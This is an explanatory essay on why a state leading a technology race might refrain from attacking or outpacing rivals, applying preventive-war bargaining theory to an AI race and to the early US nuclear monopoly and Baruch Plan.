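# Restraint by the Leader in a Technology Race Before Rivals Catch Up

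## What does it mean for a technological leader to hold back?

A technological leader is a state that is ahead of its rivals in a technology that matters for military or economic power. The United States led in nuclear weapons after 1945, when no other country had them, and most analysts judge that it leads in artificial intelligence (AI) now. While the lead lasts, the leader can use it to attack its rivals, sabotage their programmes, or extract concessions by threat. It can also try to extend its lead, or it can hold back, knowing that a rival may catch up in the meantime.

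Holding back is hard to explain, because a lost lead may never return. Governments nevertheless seem to have done it. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that the United States took no military action to stop the Soviet Union, and then China, from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century. But these may not have been acts of restraint. A state may leave a rival alone because it cannot stop the rival, does not realise how large its own lead is, or does not much care.

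Writers on AI policy have revived the question. Some expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give the first state that has it an enormous advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeatedly quotes the 2024 essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. If he is right, rivals would have reason to act before the leader achieved superintelligence.

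### Kinds of restraint

A government can practise one kind of restraint while doing the opposite of another.

Restraint in use means not using a lead to attack, sabotage or coerce rivals. The best-known example is that the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme, though it went on building nuclear weapons itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a narrower version for AI, in which the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if it had systems that made doing so easy. This definition allows a good deal of lesser coercion, and the paper sets aside the option of never building such systems.

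Restraint in development means deliberately not building the next step, or building it more slowly than one could. In AI, the slower version is called pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. Aschenbrenner proposed a limited form of pacing, in which the United States would race to get ahead, then "cash in" part of the lead by spending extra effort on making its systems safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, read this plan as combining a slowdown with coercion, because it also seems to assume that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into a safety regime or else disarm and overthrow its government.

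Avoiding provocation means forgoing steps that rivals would read as a bid for dominance and might answer with sabotage or attack. Patell and Guest give a Cold War example: at certain points the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. It kept a very large arsenal throughout. (The Soviet Union could retaliate for most of that period, so the example illustrates the kind of act better than it illustrates one-sided restraint.)

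*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, recommends restraint in using AI but not in developing it. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like subjugation. Washington would also keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

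"Restraint" has another, largely unrelated meaning in American foreign-policy debate. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Lonergan and Jensen use it for a grand strategy that replaces some military commitments abroad with trade and diplomacy, and they pair it with lighter regulation and heavy investment in AI at home. A government could adopt their entire strategy and still develop AI as fast as it could.

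### What counts as being ahead

A lead is relative to a rival and a purpose. Analysts at RAND compare national competition in AI to a pentathlon. One event is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The others are military benefit, adoption across the economy, dominance of the global AI ecosystem, and the management of large-scale risk. A country can be well ahead in one event and behind in another.

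Parity is the point at which a rival's capability is close enough that the leader's advantage no longer decides outcomes. A rival can reach it long before the two sides are equal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered capability levels. Suppose AI is at level 1 today, and AI at some much higher level N would overwhelm a rival still at level 1. It might not overwhelm a rival at level N − 1. If the rival stays one level behind throughout the race, the leader may reach N and still be unable to impose anything on it.

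Aschenbrenner would answer that the steps may become very large. If AI systems speed up their own improvement, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much capabilities improve in a month, which measuring the lead in months does not settle.

A decisive strategic advantage, at the far end of the scale, is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two grades of AI-enabled power. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance as well. Only the monopoly looks decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, since *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman,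 2025) argues that the leader would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. That might require finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence.

Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They rightly add that a foreign government could still decide to attack because it fears such an advantage.

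### Attack and deterrence

A preventive attack aims to stop an adversary from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. Levy sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later", meaning that the attacker would rather fight soon than risk fighting later on worse terms. His examples include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, both meant to keep an adversary from acquiring nuclear weapons.

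In most such cases the stronger state attacks a rising one. With AI, people often fear the reverse, that a weaker rival will attack a leader it will soon be unable to catch. Levy's account covers this too, but he thinks weaker states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger adversaries whose advantage is growing. He gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as the exception.

One obstacle to a deal between the two sides is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will have reason to break it once it is stronger. A leader can promise today not to exploit the power it will have in five years, but the rival has to ask what would hold the leader to that promise then. A partial remedy is costly signals, which are actions that convey a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them.

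Deterrence can change a potential attacker's calculation in two ways. Deterrence by punishment leads the attacker to expect unacceptable damage in return, while deterrence by denial leads it to expect that the attack will fail. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the term "deterrence by denial" to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1960. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a parked car so that thieves look elsewhere. Troops stationed on a border can serve either purpose. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) explains that a denial force must be strong enough to make victory on the spot impossible or difficult, whereas a small "tripwire" force is meant to trigger retaliation.

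Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment both carry over to AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr proposes dispersing and hardening it. These measures work mostly by denial. Between nuclear powers, punishment rests on second-strike capability, which means having forces that would survive a first attack and could retaliate.

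*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic treatment of the AGI race, has a short formula for what a second strike does to the attacker's calculation. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the up-front cost of the attack. Striking pays only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

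If D = 100 and I = 1, in any common unit, and the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, winning has to be worth about 12. At a 10 per cent chance it has to be worth 910, and the threshold grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

### Three phases of a race

During a one-sided lead, the leader can use the technology against its rival, and the rival cannot respond with the same technology (π is high in the formula). Fear of such a response therefore cannot explain the leader's restraint in this phase. The term "one-sided lead" refers only to the technology, since the rival may have other means of doing harm, such as a large army.

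The preventive motive should be strongest when the rival has, or will soon have, a working programme and the leader can see its advantage running out. Levy expects this motive to grow with the size of the coming shift in power and with the belief that the shift is permanent. He thinks speed may matter too, because a fast shift leaves little time to find allies or reach a settlement. The leader also has more to lose from slowing its own work at this stage than it did when the rival was far behind.

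Two sides are mutually vulnerable once each could do the other unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first blow. Each then refrains from attack because the other could retaliate, which is known as mutual deterrence. A leader that keeps the peace in these conditions may be prudent or well-meaning, but its conduct is little evidence of what it would do to a rival that could not retaliate.

A race need not pass through the phases in this order. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. Each technology also has its own phases. China and the United States are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, regardless of who leads in AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state with AGI dominates everyone else in every domain, and concludes from this that the AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike.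 Mazarr rejects that assumption. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will.

### Telling restraint from its look-alikes

The fact that a leader did not attack, or did not build, is by itself weak evidence of restraint. Four questions help identify which cases involve restraint.

1. Could the leader have done it? For a preventive strike, Levy's considerations are a good guide: how likely the strike was to degrade the rival's capability, how soon the rival could rebuild, and how it might respond. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the absence of American air strikes on Chinese data centres tells us next to nothing about American intentions.
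2. Did the people in charge know that they were ahead, and which way the balance was moving? Their beliefs at the time are what count. Levy notes that Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and that this expectation was critical to the policy of appeasement. With AI the difficulty is worse, because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it as one counts planes or missiles.
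3. Did anyone with influence want to do it? Rendall and colleagues cite Washington's repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips, including permission under certain conditions to ship Nvidia's H200 to China, as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced. This is not yet restraint. A government that sells chips because it wants the trade has given up nothing that it was trying to keep.
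4. Could the rival already retaliate with unacceptable damage? If so, mutual deterrence may explain the outcome without any help from restraint.

Restraint is clearest when leaders had a real option to act, knew they had it, and rejected it even though somebody urged them to use it, while the rival was still unable to retaliate. The best evidence is a record from the time, such as war plans, intelligence estimates, or minutes of a meeting at which the proposal lost. Levy mentions American debates in 1994 over a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities. A debate like that rules out lack of interest as the reason for holding back, though it leaves open whether the strike would have worked and how North Korea would have responded.

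The test is much the same for a weapon that nobody built. The leader held back if it had the scientists, the money and a design that looked feasible, but stopped anyway. A programme that ended because the engineering failed does not count as restraint.

Restraint does not depend on motive. A leader that declines to attack because the consequences would be too severe has still shown restraint, provided that it could have borne them. The line between restraint and inability is blurry in such cases. If a successful attack would have led to the loss of the leader's own cities, it means very little to say that the leader could have borne the consequences, and reasonable people will classify some cases differently.

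### Why the question arises for AI

An information paper on AI from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, judges that China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which most AI products run) and in the hardware to run advanced ones (NIPP, 2026). It also argues that slowing everyone else down would benefit China. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI executives assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Still, China is the nearest competitor, and Rendall and colleagues place both countries at the forefront of AI development. The United States therefore looks like a leader with a rival close behind, which is when the choice between using a lead, extending it and holding back is most awkward.

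Observers disagree about whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could start one.

Unlike the early nuclear programmes, AI development is mostly run by companies. Lonergan and Jensen put Amazon's 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion, Google's at $85 billion and Meta's at $72 billion. The Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that Patell and Guest cite had a ceiling of $200 million. This complicates the test, because a company's decision to delay a model for its own reasons does not show that its government is restrained. A government that wanted slower research would also first have to make the companies comply.

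Rivals may ignore the distinction between companies and states. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four directions that events could take, which include the leader's options. One is an internationally coordinated halt, in which everyone would restrain development at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work, favours this option. In the "US National Project" scenario, the government races for unilateral control over AI, extending its lead in order to use it. The "Light-Touch" scenario resembles the present, with companies building AI and the government intervening little. Research might slow down then, but not because a government had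 chosen restraint.

The remaining scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", resembles what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A leader under that threat might go slowly to avoid provoking its rivals, whatever its own preference. Barnett and Scher worry that the arrangement would stay stable only while each side could monitor and disrupt the other's AI projects.

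## Why would a leader hold back while rivals are still weak?

A leader has the best odds against a rival while the rival is weak, so waiting looks like a mistake in narrowly strategic terms. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Good odds alone do not explain why anyone would fight, though. War harms both sides, and a rising rival has strong reason to offer the leader concessions to avoid war while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) attributes the failure of such a deal between two rational governments to a commitment problem. The rival can make concessions today but can only promise future ones, and no authority above states can enforce that promise. Once the rival is stronger, war will be a worse option for the leader, so the rival will be able to demand more and will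 have reason to do so. The leader foresees this and attacks if the coming loss is large enough.

The argument holds even if the rival is neither hostile nor deceitful. In Fearon's model, each government knows exactly what the other wants, and they agree about who is stronger. The argument also holds if the leader expects no attack, because the leader fears the terms of peace it will have to accept later. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

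In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates the most that a rising rival can credibly promise the leader. The rival can give up everything there is to divide today, but for the future it can promise only what would remain after it took as much as it could get by fighting, since nobody would believe it would settle for less. If the two amounts together are less than the leader can get by fighting now, the leader fights. Equivalently, war occurs when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

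### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a prize such as control of a region is worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. The leader values each period half as much as the one before (a discount factor, δ, of 0.5), so holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the leader fights today, it wins with probability 0.9 and loses 0.3 from the war whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.5.

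If the leader waits, the rival can concede at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will concede only enough to keep the leader from fighting, so the leader also receives the value of a war at its new odds of winning, discounted by half.

| Leader's chance of winning next period | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of a war next period | Most that waiting is worth | Choice |
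|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.15 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Below zero | 1 | Wait |

In the last row, a later war would have negative value for the leader, so the rival need not concede anything after today. The leader still waits, because one period of the prize is better than a ruinous war. With a fall to 0.3, the leader no longer wants to fight once war costs more than 0.8, or 40 per cent of the prize's total value.

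The middle row shows the commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a permanent 80–20 split, worth 1.6 to the leader and 0.4 to the rival, to war. But the leader knows in advance that once the odds have shifted, the rival can cut the leader's share from 0.8 to 0.15 per period without provoking an attack. Powell's more generous limit on promises still does not prevent war. If war would cost the rival 0.3 as well, the rival can credibly promise the leader 0.9 from the next period on, but this makes waiting worth only 1.45.

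Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and next period, and c is the leader's cost of war. In the middle row the left side is 0.25 and the right side 0.075. (The formula leaves out the fact that the rival cannot take more than the whole prize, so it is only approximate when war is very costly.)

### What changes when the assumptions fail

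In the example, the leader's chance of winning falls in a single step. Suppose instead that it falls over three periods, from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.5, then to 0.3. At each stage the rival can concede enough to make waiting at least as good for the leader as fighting, so there is no war, although the leader ends up just as weak. A leader can therefore lose its whole advantage gradually without ever doing better by attacking, while a sudden drop of the same size would lead it to fight. This matters for AI because people disagree widely about how large the steps will be.

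Patience makes war more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. If the cost of war rises in proportion, to 1.5, and the leader's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, fighting is worth 7.5 and waiting at most 5.95. The leader therefore goes to war over the same mild decline it tolerated in the first row.

The example also treats victory as final. If winning secured the prize for only two periods before the rival took it all back, the leader in the middle row would get 1.05 by fighting and up to 1.075 by waiting, so it would narrowly prefer to wait. Attacks on research programmes may often bring only temporary gains like this, because scientists can rebuild.

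Both sides in the example know the odds, but in 1904 Russia and Japan disagreed about them. Japan worried that the completion of the trans-Siberian railway would shift the balance in East Asia, which is a preventive motive. Fearon, however, uses the war to illustrate private information. Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well the Japanese army could fight, and they could not reveal this without spoiling their plans. The Tsar's government refused serious concessions because it thought Japan would not dare attack. Such disagreement can cause a war without any shift in power. It can also make a leader hold back because the leader has not noticed that power is shifting.

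A rival may be able to limit its own growth, too. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory allowed others matching gains, as an example of this. But a rival would find it harder to give up knowledge than territory.

Powell adds a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. The example includes the cost of war but no cost of peace, yet a state that deters an adversary must pay for its forces every year. If that expense is high enough, the state may prefer one war that removes the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial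 government".

### When the motive is strongest

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy writes that the strength of the preventive motive depends on the size and speed of the shift in power, the likelihood of a later war, and the state's chances of victory. In his later work he adds that even a small shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival past a threshold, especially the nuclear one. The threat may also come from a coalition. In 1914, German military leaders were confident that they could defeat Russia on its own for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

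According to Levy, the political scientist Dale Copeland has built the fullest theory of the subject. Copeland argues that a shift in power is more dangerous when there are only two leading states, because the declining state has fewer potential allies and worries less that a war will leave it exposed to a third power. If the United States and China are the only two serious contenders in AI, his reasoning implies a stronger preventive motive than in a race among five or six countries. He also argues that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected trade restrictions to cut off resources they badly needed, leading to economic and military decline, and saw war as the lesser evil.

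The historical record gives the theory only partial support. Austria and Germany had a clear preventive motive in 1914, and Fearon thinks Russia could not have satisfied them by promising restraint in the Balkans, because the promise would have been unenforceable. But he notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so the preventive motive did not cause the war by itself. Levy knows of no war that this motive was sufficient to cause. It seems to make governments more willing to take risks in existing disputes.

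People who apply the theory to AI disagree about the risk of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from Fearon's argument that there is a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's, which would make the leader the more likely attacker.

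### Reasons to hold back

Leaders often hold back anyway. Several of the reasons below may apply at once, but they differ in what historians should find in the archives and when the restraint should end.

The plainest reason is the losses a war would bring. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". In Powell's version of the model, roughly speaking, no shift in power is large enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile if both states are very patient and war would destroy half of what they are fighting over. Planners who expected to win but still advised against war because of the losses would be evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the leader should also act when a less damaging method, such as covert sabotage, becomes available. A leader that rejects even that method probably has some other reason.

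Leaders may also doubt what their lead can achieve. If the leader in the middle row had only a 0.6 chance of winning today, fighting would be worth 0.9 and waiting would be worth up to 1.15. Even a military victory may not be enough. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that British leaders rejected force against Germany in 1936 partly because they feared it would not solve their security problems and would leave an unstable and illegitimate political order. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Support for this explanation would require estimates from the time that an attack had poor odds or would have only brief effects, and signs that interest in attacking rose when the estimates improved. If the odds were very poor, the leader was closer to being unable to attack than to choosing restraint.

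A third possibility is that the leader does not expect the rival to catch up. Suppose the leader in the middle row thinks its chance of winning may fall to 0.3 next period or stay at 0.9 for good. It should fight only if it puts the probability of the fall above about 42 per cent. The best evidence for this explanation is intelligence forecasts that put the rival's success far in the future, followed by growing pressure to act when a surprise shortens them. Such a leader gives up little by waiting, so its patience while it feels safe is poor evidence of how it would behave close to parity. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from American restraint in AI as long as officials assume that they can stay ahead.

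Scholars have argued most about moral norms and domestic politics. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller, 1992) claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, although authoritarian powers in decline had preferred to do so. Democracies had instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. Part of the reason may be moral. Schweller cites the international-relations theorist Hans Morgenthau, who thought democratic public opinion abhorred preventive war. Levy points out that elected leaders also have a selfish reason to wait, because a war now hurts them politically, whereas the consequences of delay may fall on their successors. In the model, this is a low discount factor, which favours peace.

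Schweller argues only that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents, not weak ones. He counts a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, so his evidence would normally exclude a single air raid on a reactor. Authoritarian states sometimes wait too. Schweller notes that France, for example, did not intervene in the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 to stop the winner from uniting the German states.

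Levy thinks the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars is too strong. He finds it plausible that they are more constrained than other states, but thinks this still needs testing. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Silverstone observed in the Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) that it would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought. According to Levy, American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as their main justification. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, so the war does not refute Schweller's narrower argument, but it does count against the idea that democratic voters will always reject a preventive war.

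Domestic politics can also push towards war. In one of Powell's models, the ruling faction prefers to fight because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. Psychology may have the same effect, since Levy cites evidence that people take more risks when they face losses. Covert options help show whether a leader is holding back out of conscience or concern about elections. A leader that mainly fears its voters should be more willing to sabotage a rival in secret, while one that thinks unprovoked attack is wrong should reject secret sabotage too.

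Allies can restrain a leader by objecting. *Preventive Wars*, in The National Interest, recounts that after Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, Margaret Thatcher condemned the raid and the Reagan administration supported a unanimous UN Security Council resolution condemning it. Allies also give a declining state an alternative to fighting, because a coalition may be able to contain a rival that the leader could not contain alone. But an ally that feels more exposed than the leader may want it to act, and Levy notes that American concern about Iraq's nuclear ambitions was partly concern for allies. If allies are the reason for restraint, the leader should become more willing to attack when they consent or when the alliance weakens. Diplomatic records should also show officials giving weight to allies' objections before the decision, since officials can easily cite objections afterwards.

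A leader may also hold back for fear of provoking a faster race. A threat or an attack may persuade the rival, and countries that were only watching, to arm sooner. Rendall and colleagues worry, for example, that American talk could start an AI race with China. Levy notes that a preventive strike might instead deter other challengers, and that scholars had not yet investigated when it does one or the other. This reason for restraint depends heavily on how the rival behaves. If China were already working as fast as it could, American restraint could not prevent a race. Evidence for this explanation would be a rival whose spending follows the leader's moves and a leader that gave up a useful step because it expected a response. A leader that took the step in secret to avoid alarming its rival would not count.

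The last reason is danger from the technology itself, which the bargaining model leaves out because its prize is always good to have. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race adds a risk that earlier arms races lacked, that humans lose control of the systems they build, in which case the country that finished first would have won nothing. This is a reason for restraint in development, and researchers try to measure its strength with models that trade speed against safety. It gives less support to restraint in use, because a leader that thinks a technology could be catastrophic has an additional motive to sabotage a careless rival.

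Fear of the technology should make a leader slow down after accidents or worrying test results, whatever its rival is doing. It should also make the leader stop only the hazardous line of work and compete as hard as before elsewhere. But a frightened leader may race anyway if it believes its rival will build the same thing with less care. It might then slow down only when its lead felt comfortable, which an outside observer could easily mistake for complacency.

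## Why did the United States not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union?

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and for several years afterwards its arsenal was many times larger than the Soviet one. It never attacked the Soviet Union, even as relations worsened and Soviet scientists worked on a bomb. This looks like the clearest case in history of a leader holding back while far ahead. How clear it is depends partly on numbers that very few people knew at the time.

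### The size of the lead

The usual estimates of the American stockpile come from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, the work of an American environmental organisation.

| Year | US warheads at year's end (NRDC) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 11 | Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 32 | |
| 1948 | 110 | Soviet blockade of Berlin begins |
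| 1949 | 235 | First Soviet test |
| 1950 | 369 | NSC-68; Korean War begins |
| 1951 | 640 | |
| 1952 | 1,005 | First American hydrogen device |
| 1953 | 1,436 | Eisenhower takes office |
| 1954 | 2,063 | Washington formally rejects preventive war |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same totals for the early years. The government's figures are lower, at about 50 weapons for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The energy secretary did not release the official numbers for this period until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

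The United States could have done less at short notice than even the official count suggests. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bombs, reported to President Truman in April 1947, it probably had parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. A team of about forty people needed about two days to assemble one. Through most of 1948, only about 30 B-29 bombers were modified to carry an atomic bomb. They all belonged to one unit in New Mexico and needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. By 1950 the Air Force had more than 200 suitable aircraft.

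Secrecy hid this weakness from Americans as well as from Moscow. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that set up the Commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Many people who argued about using the monopoly therefore had little idea how large the arsenal was.

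### When Americans expected a Soviet bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, in line with their longer estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years.

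Intelligence analysts' estimates fell in between. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* puts the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It mentions a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The CIA repeated both dates on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

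American aircraft picked up the fallout, and on 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific (Burr, 2019). Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", but that is true only of the earliest date it had forecast. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* attributes the error partly to analysts who were preoccupied with the "big picture" of Soviet intentions.

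The CIA had warned that its long-range estimates were guesswork. Still, an official who took its estimate of mid-1953 seriously in the summer of 1948 would have thought the United States had five years left to act.

### The offer of international control

The US government considered giving up its monopoly. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal to work out how countries could jointly control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of their report.

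Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumes that the US monopoly would end anyway, and expects the situation to change profoundly within "five to twenty years". It proposes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous facilities and materials everywhere, so that no country would legally own bombs, stockpiles or the plants that could make them. This would make inspection easier, because anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own to respond with.

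The consultants left much of the timetable to negotiation, but they thought some steps had to come in a certain order:

1. During the first talks at the United Nations, the United States would disclose enough theory for other delegations to understand the plan. This would include almost none of the practical know-how.
2. Once governments had ratified a charter, the Authority would take control of uranium and other raw materials, and members would give it all the knowledge that this job required.
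3. The Authority would take over or build plants, with further disclosures as it began each kind of work. Information about weapons could wait until a late stage.

The consultants thought the early disclosures might speed up a rival programme by about a year, or perhaps not at all. American plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed. Acheson (1946), in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, told the secretary of state that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the plan began.

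Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Baruch's one major change was to insist on specific penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He reasoned that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months.

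Baruch also said explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that eliminated American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would first sign a convention banning the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months; controls could follow. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the American plan on 31 December 1946. In June 1948 it vetoed a Security Council resolution supporting the plan, despite a vote of nine to two in favour. By then Soviet delegates were willing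 to let prohibition and control begin at the same time, but they had not accepted the form of control that Washington wanted.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse the plan. According to the State Department, Philip Jessup, the American delegate in 1948, said that Soviet leaders saw it as an infringement of sovereignty. Foreign managers would have run part of Soviet industry, and foreign surveyors would have searched a very secretive country for uranium. The veto clause would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by a Security Council in which it was heavily outnumbered. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that week that some delegates in New York privately called the clause "unrealistic".

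The order of steps was probably a bigger obstacle than any single clause. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If Washington then walked away, it would have kept its stockpile and factories and gained a good deal of information about Soviet territory. Under Gromyko's version, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Both governments faced the commitment problem, and each wanted the other to take the irreversible step first.

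A better timetable might not have worked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents, many from the last three months of 1946, in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, follow the talks closely. But according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. American enthusiasm faded, and by 1950 officials were writing that, unless Soviet policy changed in other ways, the United States would have to think very carefully before accepting effective controls on atomic and conventional weapons.

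### Stalin's response and the Berlin crisis

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee with first claim on resources, without waiting for diplomacy. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin did not expect an early American attack and was more worried that Washington would use the bomb to intimidate him. To avoid looking intimidated, Stalin kept large forces in Europe and conceded little in negotiations, while taking some care to avoid war.

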